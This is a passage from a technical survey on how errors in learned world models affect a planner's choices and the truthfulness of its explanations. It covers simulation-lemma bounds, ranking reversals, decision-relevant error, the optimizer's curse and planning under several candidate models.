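where V is a policy's value in the environment and V̂ is the value of the same policy in the model.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives the full proof, which adds up the errors made at each step. At worst, the model moves a share ε of the probability from the worst possible next state to the best. With ε = 0.01, this changes the policy's value by at most 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09 points. The same error can occur at every later step, but discounting shrinks its effect each time, so the total is at most 0.09 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 points.

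When a planner compares two fixed policies, its estimate of one value could be 0.9 points too high and its estimate of the other 0.9 too low. The lemma therefore guarantees that the policy with the higher estimate is better only if the estimates differ by more than 1.8 points. If the estimates are 7 for policy A and 5 for policy B, A is better. If they are 7 and 6, B could be better, because the true values might be 6.1 for A and 6.9 for B.

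The claim "this was optimal" weakens in the same way. A policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the best policy in the environment by up to twice the error of a single value. With these numbers, the planner can claim only that no other policy is more than 1.8 points better. (Errors also tend to favour the chosen plan, because the planner picked it for its high value in the model.)

### Why the bound is usually too high

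Part of the problem is double counting. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof adds a fresh 1% error at every step, even for probability that the model has already misplaced. They instead track how much of the two distributions still coincides, which after t steps is at least 0.99ᵗ. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives the bound

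1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or about 0.83 points instead of 0.9, and so a margin of 1.65 instead of 1.8. The improvement is much larger when the planner looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the usual lemma allows an error of 495 points on a scale that stops at 100, while Lobel and Parr's bound is 83.

The bound cannot be made tighter using γ and ε alone, because there is a case that reaches it. In this case, a state gives a reward of one point per step forever, but the model adds a 1% risk at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward forever.

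Few real errors are that damaging. The lemma takes the largest error anywhere in the model and assumes that the policy meets it at every step. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) includes a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits, so a badly modelled room adds little if the robot rarely enters it. Misplaced probability also tends to move between states of similar value rather than from the worst to the best. Errors can also cancel when two plans are compared. If the robot's plan and the owner's alternative both begin with the same lift ride, a mistake about how long the ride takes changes both estimates equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

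The margin test also requires a value for ε. It takes about 3,500 rides to estimate a jam rate of one in ten to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and the lemma requires that accuracy for every action in every state. Kearns and Singh's algorithm treats a state as known only after the agent has tried every action there often enough. It merges all other states into a single state with zero reward.

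### When the model leaves out a variable

The lemma does not apply when the model is missing a state variable. Kearns and Singh require the model and the environment to have the same states, and they assume that the agent can observe its current state.

Suppose the lift jams on every ride on maintenance days, which are one day in ten, and never on other days. A model with no variable for maintenance can still have the right overall frequency. Someone who checks it against a year's records will find that one ride in ten jammed, as predicted, and may conclude that ε = 0. Any advantage, however small, would then pass the margin test. But if the robot has just been stuck in the lift and has to make a second trip the same day, the model still predicts an average ride of two minutes, but this ride is certain to take eleven. The robot will call the lift optimal although the ramp is eight minutes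 faster.

Adding the variable afterwards doesn't make the bound useful. On a maintenance day the true distance is 0.9, so the bound allows an error of 81 points on a ten-point scale. Oberst and Sontag's sepsis model, which lacked the patients' glucose levels, is a more serious example of the same failure.

### Small errors that reverse a ranking

A contrastive explanation depends on whether the model ranks the two options correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model and an environment exploitable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. If policies may choose actions at random, with any probabilities, almost every wrong model is exploitable. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as the environment does, and cases in which every policy is equally good.

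The proof uses small adjustments to a policy's probabilities. If some adjustment raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in the environment, the model and the environment rank the original and adjusted policies in opposite orders. If no adjustment to any policy does this, the two values always rise and fall together, so the model and the environment must rank all policies the same way. The result holds even for policies that are all close to optimal.

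If users can ask about any policy, a planner with a wrong model will therefore give a false answer to some question of the form "why A rather than B?" But the difference between the two policies may be too small to matter. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, A cannot be better by more than 0.83 points in the model while B is better by more than 0.83 points in the environment. This limit grows roughly with the square of how far ahead the planner looks. At γ = 0.99, the same 1% error raises the limit to about 50 points each way, on a scale of 100.

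The theorem does not apply to a planner that considers only policies without random choices, because the number of such policies is finite. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no simple condition that would rule out reversals in that case either.

*First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) constructs a severe reversal from two nearly identical MDPs. An agent must go right or left. Going right earns 1 point immediately. Going left earns nothing until the end of a long corridor, where the reward is worth 1.01 points after discounting. In the first MDP, an agent that goes left always reaches the end, so going left is optimal.

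The second MDP differs only in that each step along the corridor has a 1% chance of leaving the agent stuck for good. A single such step lowers the value of going left to 0.9999, just below that of going right, and 100 steps lower it to about 0.37. A coin toss between left and right would now be better than the policy that was optimal in the first MDP. Always going right is optimal in the second MDP and scores only 0.01 points below the optimum in the first.

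Li and colleagues blame sparse rewards, since everything depends on a single reward at the end. The size of that reward also matters. With γ = 0.9 and 100 steps, it has to be about 38,000 points to be worth 1.01 at the start. The simulation lemma covers this case, but because the values range so widely, its bound allows an error of more than 3,000 points. A planner with the first MDP as its model could truthfully report that going left was optimal in the model. Its owner would learn more from hearing that the advantage was 1% and depended on all hundred steps succeeding.

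### Right choices and wrong reasons

A robot that says its choice was optimal usually gives reasons too, and these can be false even when the choice is right, as with the shopping robot's old price on the day the till was out of order. The robot that took the lift might make any of the following statements, each of which remains true up to a different amount of error in the jam rate.

| Statement | True if the lift jams |
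|---|---|
| "The lift usually takes one minute." | less than 50% of the time |
| "The lift is faster than the ramp on average." | less than 20% of the time |
| "The lift saves at least half a minute on average." | at most 15% of the time |
| "The lift saves a minute on average." | exactly 10% of the time |

If the true rate is 18%, taking the lift is still optimal, but it saves only 12 seconds on average. An owner who believes the robot's explanation that it saves a minute may decide against repairing the ramp, or pay for a lift pass that isn't worth the money.

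A robot can also give true reasons for a wrong choice. If the lift's true jam rate is 30%, the robot should have used the ramp. It could still explain truthfully that the lift usually takes one minute and the ramp always takes three. An owner who checked those statements against the building's records would find no error, because the explanation omits how often the lift jams and how long a jam lasts. Whether the reasons are true and whether the choice was right therefore need separate checks.

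### Models that need only the right values

Some researchers deliberately build models that support good choices without describing the environment accurately. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited memory should not spend it on predicting details that never affect its plans. A planner uses its model mainly to calculate expressions of the form

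expected reward now + γ · (expected value of v at the next state),

where v is a function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of its value. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if this calculation has the same result in both models for every policy and every function in those sets.

Value-equivalent models can describe very different events. Suppose a parcel that a courier robot leaves at reception will always reach the recipient safely but late, which is worth 5 points. The robot's model instead predicts an even chance that the parcel will arrive on time, worth 10 points, or get lost, worth nothing. The expected value is 5 in both cases, so if carrying the parcel upstairs is worth 6, the robot will correctly carry it upstairs. But if its owner asks why it didn't use reception, it may answer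 that half the parcels left there get lost, which is false.

The error appears when the model is used to predict something other than value. Let v be 1 if the parcel is lost and 0 otherwise, so that its expectation is the probability of loss. This probability is 0.5 in the model and 0 in the environment, so the two are no longer equivalent once the set of functions includes v.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that eventually only the true model remains. They also bound how fast the set shrinks. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 independent dimensions. Requiring the right answer for ten independent functions, under policies that cover all four actions, can still leave as many as 36,000 of those dimensions free. It takes 100 independent functions, one for each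 state, to fix the model completely.

In their experiments on small navigation and control tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models of the same size trained to predict the next state. The advantage was greatest for small models. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, describes the benefit as being able to ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task, but a user may still ask about those aspects.

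### Where the errors fall

If a planner depends on only part of its model, total error should be a poor guide to how well it plans. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in an 8 × 8 grid divided by a wall with one door. The agent must fetch a key, open the door and reach a goal on the other side within 60 steps. Six of the twelve state variables matter to the task: the agent's and the key's coordinates (two each), whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe a fixed colour, a bit that flips at every step and two objects that move at random, and they affect neither the reward nor the relevant variables.

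Wang and colleagues made 48 models by adding random noise to the true dynamics, with separate noise settings for the relevant and irrelevant variables. They also included seven neural networks trained on recorded steps, for a total of 55 models. The same kind of planner used each model to search a few steps ahead, took the first action of the best plan, and planned again from the actual state.

They compared two measures of error. Total error is the squared difference between predicted and actual states, averaged over all twelve variables and ten steps of prediction. Decision-relevant prediction error, or DRPE, gives weight only to variables that affect the decision:

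DRPE = average over t = 1, …, H of Σ wⱼ · (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)².

Here ŝₜⱼ and sₜⱼ are the predicted and actual values of variable j at step t, H is the number of steps, and the whole expression is averaged over many starting states and action sequences. The weights wⱼ are zero for irrelevant variables and add up to 1.

Across the 55 models, the rate at which the agent reached the goal had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, but −0.84 with DRPE. Among the 48 models with added noise, the correlation with DRPE was −0.98. (At −1, more error would always go with less success.) Giving all six relevant variables equal weight worked as well as using weights calculated from the true values, so the weights did not need to be precise.

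| Model | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics, no noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant variables only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Network trained only on relevant variables | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

The two middle rows have almost the same total error, but a difference of 60 percentage points in success. (Even the true dynamics leave some error, because nobody can predict the objects that move at random.)

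Three propositions account for this pattern:

1. If two models make the same predictions about the relevant variables wherever the planner looks, the agent acts identically with both. The planner scores each action using only those variables, so it gets the same scores and picks the same actions.
2. Two models can have almost the same total error and still differ greatly in the reward they lead to. One puts its noise on irrelevant variables, which costs nothing. The other puts enough noise on the relevant ones that the agent's choices hardly depend on where it is. The difference can come arbitrarily close to the gap between the best policy and the best fixed sequence of actions.
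3. Errors that are too small to move a prediction into a different grid cell have no effect, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell.

The third proposition explains why success stayed at 97% while the noise was small and then fell steeply. It also explains why noise did more harm when the planner searched deeper, since small errors add up over imagined steps until they push the prediction into another cell.

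The relevant variables depend on the task. In a second version of the grid, the fixed colour showed which of two goals was safe and which was a hazard. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour and one with noise on the flipping bit. Both had succeeded 97% of the time in the first task. In the second, the success rate of the model with noise on the colour fell to 82%, although its total error was slightly lower than the other's.

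The strong correlations partly reflect the experiment's setup. The planner reads only the relevant variables, so noise on the others could not do harm, and Wang and colleagues accept that decisions depend on decision-relevant state by definition. The seven neural networks are a less artificial test, and neither measure worked on them, since more error went with slightly more success (a correlation of +0.43 for both measures).

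The network in the last row of the table had the lowest DRPE of the seven but the worst success rate. Because it was trained only on the relevant variables, it made wild predictions about the rest. Those predictions became its input for the next imagined step, so its inputs ended up far from anything in its training data.

In a separate test, another network learned from 12,000 random steps that hardly ever included picking up the key. Its average error was small on every variable. But when the agent picked up the key, the network predicted 0.19 for the "carrying" variable, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every plan through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. If asked why it hadn't gone through the door, a robot with this model would have said that it was impossible. That answer depends entirely on the prediction for one rare event, which has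 little effect on an error averaged over thousands of steps.

Wang and colleagues also tried to identify the relevant variables from data, by training a network to estimate the value of each state and measuring how much its estimates changed when they altered one variable at a time. This method put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant variables, and DRPE calculated with these weights did no better than total error, with a correlation of −0.24. Knowing the relevant variables only approximately can be just as bad. Adding the fixed colour to the list of six relevant variables weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables did no harm, but only because the noise was equally strong on all six.

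### What an explanation adds to the requirements

A planner needs an accurate model of whatever affects its decision to choose well, and also of whatever its explanation mentions to explain that choice truthfully. In the first version of the grid, a model that constantly gets the colour wrong leads the agent to the goal as reliably as a perfect one. If the agent described its route by the colour of what it passed, the description would often be false, and the listener couldn't tell this from the agent's record of success.

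Contrastive questions, such as "why didn't you do this instead?", also require the model to be accurate about policies that the planner rejected. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of MuZero, a program that plays board and video games by planning with a learned model. The model was accurate on the kinds of trajectory it had been trained on but did poorly with unfamiliar policies. The alternative a user asks about is often unfamiliar, so the model may be least accurate about it.

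A planner can make claims that survive more model error by relying on fewer of its figures. For example, "The lift is faster as long as it jams less than one day in five" depends on the model's travel times but not on its jam rate. An owner who has seen the lift stuck twice this week can tell from this claim that the robot's choice should be rechecked.

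## Why a planner tends to overrate the plan it chose

The simulation lemma limits how far a plan's estimated value can be from its true value, but the estimate could be too high or too low. For the plan the planner chooses, it is usually too high, because overestimating a plan's value makes the planner more likely to choose it.

Suppose a planner compares three plans that are each truly worth 10 points. Each estimate is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is about 10.85 and the middle one is 10. The planner therefore reports, on average, that its chosen plan is worth about 10.85 points and beats the runner-up by about 0.85, although all three plans are equally good.

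James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision. In the example, the planner's explanation is wrong, but the planner loses nothing because any other choice would have been just as good.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers any unbiased estimates. Let A be the chosen plan and B the plan that is truly best, with estimates V(A) and V(B) and true values v(A) and v(B). The planner chose A, so V(A) is at least as high as V(B), and therefore

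V(A) − v(A) ≥ V(B) − v(A) = [V(B) − v(B)] + [v(B) − v(A)].

The first bracket is the error in B's estimate, which averages zero. The second is the amount by which A falls short of the best plan, which is never negative. So on average, the planner overrates the plan it chose by at least the amount that plan falls short of the best one. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, states the result in this stronger form.

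The overestimate grows with the number of plans. If all the plans are equally good, it is 0.85 for three plans, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. It is smaller if the plans' true values differ, because the choice then depends less on errors in the estimates. The table shows three plans whose true values are evenly spaced.

| Difference between one plan and the next | Average overestimate of the chosen plan | Chance of choosing the best plan |
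|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007). The original paper gave an overestimate of 0.22 for a difference of 1, which was too low because of a mistake in the simulation.

Errors that all the plans share, such as a mistake about the lift ride that every plan begins with, do less harm because they don't make any one plan look better than the others.

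### "A is better than B"

When a planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, a contrastive explanation tends to overrate that plan and underrate the rejected ones. In the three-plan example, the estimates of the two rejected plans average 9.58, because a plan with an unluckily low estimate is more likely to be rejected. If the owner asks about one of these two at random, the chosen plan will seem about 1.27 points better.

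With ten equally good plans, that apparent advantage rises to about 1.71 points. So the planner's explanation of why its plan beats the owner's suggestion can sound more certain merely because the planner considered more plans. The advantage over the runner-up, however, falls from 0.85 points to about 0.54, because the top two of ten estimates are usually closer together than the top two of three.

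Some planners answer a question by adding the owner's suggestion as a constraint and searching again. Their comparison of the two plans is slightly less distorted, because the alternative also comes from a search for the best plan. Its value is therefore overestimated too, and part of the error cancels.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, an expectation about what plans of this kind are worth. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution around 10 with variance τ², and the estimates have errors with variance σ². The corrected estimate is then

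10 + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (estimate − 10).

If both variances are 1, this halves each estimate's distance from 10. The chosen plan's value falls from 10.85 to about 10.42, and its lead over the runner-up falls from 0.85 to about 0.42. The lead should be zero, but the correction removes only half of it because the prior assumes that the plans differ more than they do. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that the method removes the bias completely, averaged over many decisions, but the proof requires the prior to match the true spread of values.

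When all the estimates are equally accurate, shrinking them doesn't change the order of the plans, so the planner still chooses A but reports a smaller advantage. When some estimates are less accurate, the order can change, as commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* point out. Suppose the planner estimates a familiar route at 12 points with a standard error of 0.5 and an untried one at 13 with a standard error of 2. With the same prior, the familiar route shrinks to 11.6 and the untried one to 10.6. The robot should take the familiar route, and it can truthfully explain that the untried route looked better only on weak evidence.

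Another remedy is to choose a plan with one set of estimates and report its value from a second, independent set. In the three-plan example, the second estimate of the chosen plan would average 10, the correct value, because luck in the first set doesn't affect the second. The drawback is that each set uses only part of the data.

This works only if the second set is unbiased. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment method could do better than chance. Standard evaluation methods, which use a model to predict outcomes under other assignments, still showed employment gains of about 60%. They also prove that such false gains can arise even when the model is accurate on past data and the evaluation uses a separate model trained on separate data. For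 instance, both models may pull their predictions for rare cases towards the same default value, and an optimiser will favour the cases where that default is too high.

They recommend estimating a policy's value from past decisions that agree with it, which requires no predictions about untried choices. A policy may still be beneficial even if its estimated benefit was inflated. After hearing their criticism, one of the groups whose studies they had examined used the recommended approach to show that its own method did bring gains.

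### When the search finds the model's mistakes

A planner that uses a neural network as its model may compare thousands of plans. The network's errors tend to be largest for actions unlike those in its training data, so they are not independent noise. A search that can propose any sequence of actions can move step by step towards plans that score too well because of these errors.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this on models released by other researchers. Their planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, draws 300 new sequences resembling those 30, and repeats the process 30 times. After every round, they executed the current plan in a simulator.

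On a task that involves going through a door in a wall, with 148 starting positions and goals, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model predicted throughout that the plans were improving. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved.

In all 61 cases on the door task where Tian and colleagues could compare a working plan that the planner had dropped with the failing plan that replaced it, the model rated the failing plan higher. If someone had asked why the planner dropped the earlier plan, a contrastive explanation based on the model would have given the wrong answer, that the new plan ended closer to the goal.

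The effect was not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a navigation task and found them all over-optimistic by nearly the same amount. Its main method, which follows the model's gradients and might therefore exploit the model's errors more efficiently, was no more over-optimistic than random sampling. Much of the optimism in that experiment came from a value estimate deliberately fitted to the better outcomes.

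Researchers use several remedies, and each leaves a gap.

An ensemble is a group of networks, typically five to seven, trained separately on the same task. Where their predictions disagree, the planner is probably relying on guesswork, and it can subtract a penalty in proportion to the disagreement. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. An ensemble also checks only the part of the system it replaces, so one that predicts outcomes doesn't catch errors in how those outcomes are scored. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a simulated robot that planned with an ensemble of five networks opened a drawer well when a perfect scorer judged the predicted outcomes, but with a scorer learned from examples of preferences, searching harder cut its return from 842 to 650.

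Short horizons keep errors from building up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a training method that starts each imagined trajectory from a state the agent has visited and stops it after a few steps, even if the task takes hundreds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon, the farthest a planner can look ahead before the model could reverse the ranking of two policies by more than a chosen margin. However, a planner with a short horizon can explain less about the alternatives because it never computes their long-term outcomes.

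Another approach, taken in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), is to train the model on the plans that the search proposes, so that it learns what those plans really do.

Tian and colleagues added a check without changing the model. A small second network infers the movement that would connect each pair of successive predicted states, and the plan's score drops if its actions don't add up to that movement. On the door task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

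### Models that expect success

A world model can be too optimistic before any search begins. Many robot world models predict the outcome of a robot's actions as a short video, and they learn mostly from recordings of robots succeeding. Such a model can fit its training data well by learning that robots pick up cups, without learning that a robot with a loose grip drops them.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve configurations of models that predict video. It altered successful actions in one of six ways, such as weakening the grip, letting go too early or tilting the wrist. Models that accept only text received a description of the same fault. An automated judge, which agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time, then decided whether the predicted video showed the failure.

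Of the twelve models, the best preserved the failure in 87.2% of cases, the two worst did so in 12.8%, and nine did so in less than half. Skill at predicting normal actions did not help models preserve failures. Further training on one robot's demonstrations raised a model's score for completing tasks as instructed from 14% to 92% but lowered its score for preserving failures from 48.7% to 23.1%.

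Yang and colleagues assumed that the altered actions would fail, without carrying them out. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) executed the same kinds of alterations in a simulator at several levels of severity, and 1,196 of 1,680 attempts on one group of tasks still succeeded. If some of MiraBench's alterations were similarly mild, some of the predictions it counts as optimistic may have been correct.

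Xu and colleagues used their executed attempts to retrain existing models, a method they call CureWM. It adds the verified failures and the altered attempts that succeeded to the original training data. They tested it on a physical robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down, using 30 action sequences that had actually failed. A model with extra training on successes alone made predictions closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure in 27 of the 30 cases (90%). With CureWM, this fell to 10 (33%).

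Human raters found fewer false successes than the measure, which compares images numerically. Three outside raters watched predictions for half of the failed sequences. By majority vote, they saw a success in 8 of 15 videos from a model adapted only to the scene, and in none of the 15 from CureWM. The measure gave 13 and 6.

A model can also become less optimistic by predicting failure almost everywhere. On one group of simulated tasks, the models predicted success in only 2.5% of failed attempts, but they also predicted failure in over 99% of successful ones. CureWM improved the distinction between success and failure on the tasks it had trained for. The share of failures that the model rated as successes fell from 80% to 30%, while the share of successes it rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Xu and colleagues did not find that the robots performed better as a result.

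### Right about how often, wrong about where

A model that predicts the right number of failures may still predict the wrong kinds of failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot control policies inside seven world models, where each policy saw only the images the model generated. It compared the results with reference runs of the same policies from the same starting positions in a conventional simulator. The main test covered 20 two-armed tasks and five policies, with 50 runs of each policy on each task.

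When calculated separately for each task, the correlation between the policies' success rates in the best world model and in the reference averaged 0.597. For how often each policy failed at each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing, that model's correlation was 0.052. Chance variation between runs can't explain the drop, because repeating the reference runs gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903.

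In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. One policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of its reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. In one world model, it failed while grasping the small block in 6% of runs and while placing a block in 46%. An engineer who relied on that model would have tried to improve the placing instead of the grasping.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less reliable. They found 60 such changes and tested all seven models on each. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the model understated the size of the effect. In the most extreme example, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that the success rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points.

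### When such a model supplies the explanation

None of these experiments tested explanations, so what they imply for explanations is an inference.

A robot that carries a cup with a firm grip may have to explain why it didn't use a lighter grip. The most useful answer could be that it would have dropped the cup, but a robot whose model expects success will rarely give that answer. It would more likely give a minor reason, such as slightly smoother movement, and an owner who doesn't care about smoothness might tell it to use the lighter grip next time.

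In this case the model overestimates the alternative, while the optimizer's curse inflates the estimate for the chosen plan. The two biases may not cancel, because the first depends on whether a plan would really fail and the second on how the planner found it. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate would therefore not correct the comparison.

Even when the robot correctly says that the alternative would have failed, WorldFailBench gives reason to doubt its explanation of how it would have failed. An owner who is told that the robot would have dropped the block while placing it may clear more space on the table, when the real difficulty was picking the block up. The robot's answers to questions like "what if the bottle had been turned a little?" are also doubtful, because the models usually understated the effect of such changes.

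Some robots could show the user a forecast, such as a predicted picture of the finished task. The picture may look convincing because the search chose the plan for its predicted outcome. On the door task, Tian and colleagues compared the predicted final states of failing plans with the training data, and all but one were as close to that data as a real image would be. When one plan worked and another failed, the model's own score was higher for the working plan only 51% of the time. A user who inspected the forecasts would probably be no better at picking the working plan.

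Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Safe World Models* that a world model's evaluation of a system is good evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of that system. An explanation doesn't meet this condition if it compares two plans using the same model the planner used to choose between them. A second model trained on the same successful demonstrations might not meet it either, for the reason Bastani and colleagues give.

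Execution provides an independent check, but only on the chosen plan. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted images with what robots saw after acting. On most tasks, the match was closer in attempts that succeeded. On some it was closer in failures, because a robot that has stopped moving is easy to predict. A robot could record how its predictions compared with what happened and attach that record to its forecasts. On the door task, it could tell the user that only 39% of the plans it had rated this highly reached the goal. It would have no such record for the user's alternatives, because it doesn't carry out the plans it rejects.

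## Explaining a choice made under several possible models

A planner that might be using the wrong model can plan with several at once. Suppose a delivery robot has to reach an office across a courtyard that a contractor was due to pave last week. In model 1 the courtyard is paved, and in model 2 it is still loose gravel, on which the robot often gets stuck. Route A goes straight across and succeeds with probability 0.9 under model 1 and 0.4 under model 2. Route B crosses only a corner but includes a heavy door, and succeeds with probability 0.7 under model 1 and 0.6 under model 2. The robot is 80% confident in model 1.

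Averaged over the two models, route A succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and route B with probability 0.68. In the worst case, B is better, at 0.6 against 0.4. Neither route is better under both models, so "this was optimal" is an incomplete explanation unless the planner also states how it combined the models.

### Chance and model uncertainty

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) distinguishes risk, the uncertainty that remains within a model, from ambiguity, the uncertainty about which model is true. The distinction affects whether repeating a failed action can help. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* gives the example of a robot whose gripper may have a fault that stops it lifting heavy balls. Every attempt to lift a heavy ball fails if the fault exists and succeeds if it doesn't, so trying repeatedly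 doesn't improve the robot's chances, as it could if the failures were random.

The courtyard involves both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the robot takes route A, gets stuck, and somebody carries it back to the start. If A had a fixed 80% chance of success, the failure would not change that estimate, and A would still be the better route. But a failure on A is six times as likely under model 2 as under model 1. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence in model 1 should fall from 80% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 40%. A now has a 60% chance of success and B has 64%, so the robot should switch to B.

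A robot that tells its owner "A works 80% of the time" is wrong under both models, since A works either 90% or 40% of the time. If the courtyard is gravel, an owner who took the figure literally would send the robot back across it. The robot would be more accurate if it said that A works 90% of the time if the courtyard is paved, which is probably the case, and 40% of the time if it isn't. The owner would then also know to check whether the courtyard is paved.

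### Three criteria, three answers

Blesch and Eisenhauer compare three common rules for choosing under ambiguity. Subjective Bayes weights each model by its probability and picks the option with the best average. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret measures how far each option could fall short of the best option under the true model, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

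| Route | Model 1 (paved) | Model 2 (gravel) | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average favours A whenever the robot is more than 50% confident in model 1, because A gains 0.2 over B under model 1 and loses 0.2 under model 2. Maximin doesn't depend on confidence, so it would favour B even if the robot were 99% sure that the courtyard was paved, when A would succeed about 90% of the time and B about 70%. The routes tie on largest regret, at 0.2 each, and a coin toss between them would reduce it to 0.1.

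More data doesn't necessarily make the criteria agree. Blesch and Eisenhauer consider someone who draws 50 balls from an urn, with replacement, and has to guess the urn's share of black balls. One rule reports the share in the sample, and another moves that share a tenth of the way towards one half. The second rule has the better worst case, but the first does better on average if every share is equally likely beforehand.

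If the robot takes B and its owner asks why, the robot has to state the criterion it used. It could truthfully say, "B works at least 60% of the time whether or not the courtyard is paved, while A might work only 40% of the time." An owner who doesn't mind an occasional failure could then tell the robot to use A. "B was more likely to succeed" would be false, given the robot's own 80% confidence.

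The answer also has to name the models. Suppose the planner adds a third model, in which the heavy door on route B is jammed most of the day, so that B succeeds with probability 0.3 and A with 0.5. B's worst case is now 0.3 and A's is still 0.4, so the maximin choice changes to A, however unlikely the third model is. The averages would barely change if the robot gave that model a probability of 1%. But an explanation based on averages depends on the weights, which are often rough guesses. The robot can make the explanation less sensitive to errors in the weights by giving the break-even point, as in "I take A as long as I'm more than 50% sure that the courtyard is paved."

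### Plans that work under most completions

Planners that use hand-written models face the same problem when the modeller is unsure what an action requires or does. In *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, each way of settling the modeller's doubts gives one complete model, or completion. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

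R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over the completions Dᵢ in which π succeeds.

One of its examples is a plan with two actions. The first achieves the goal unless it has a precondition that the modeller only suspects. The second achieves the goal if it has a suspected effect. If the precondition and the effect each have a 50% chance of being real, the plan fails only when the precondition is real and the effect is not, so its robustness is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the modeller is 90% sure of the precondition, robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

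This calculation assumes that an action whose preconditions are not met does nothing, rather than making the whole plan fail, so the planner can add backups. In one experiment, robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks, and each manufacturer's robots had a 70% chance of sharing a fault that prevented this. A second robot from the same manufacturer would not help, because it would have the same fault. With robots from k manufacturers, the chance of success is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. When the required robustness rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the plan grew from 48 actions to 66 and used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). It would be true to explain the five robots by saying that backups made the plan more robust, but false to say that the plan needed all five.

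Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) prove in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* that calculating a plan's robustness is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which quickly becomes impractical. Their planner, PISA, instead guides its search with estimates of robustness, and it outperformed an existing planner for incomplete models in most of the domains they tried. *Domain Concretization from Examples* applies the same measure to models with missing variables by generating candidate models and choosing the plan most likely to succeed across them.

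In this literature, a "robust" plan is one that succeeds under a large share of the weighted models, so route A is more robust than route B. In the literature on robust MDPs, "robust" refers to the worst case, so route B is more robust. A robot that says only that it took the more robust route could therefore mean either A or B.

### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function of an ordinary MDP with a set 𝒫 of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. The planner looks for the policy π that achieves

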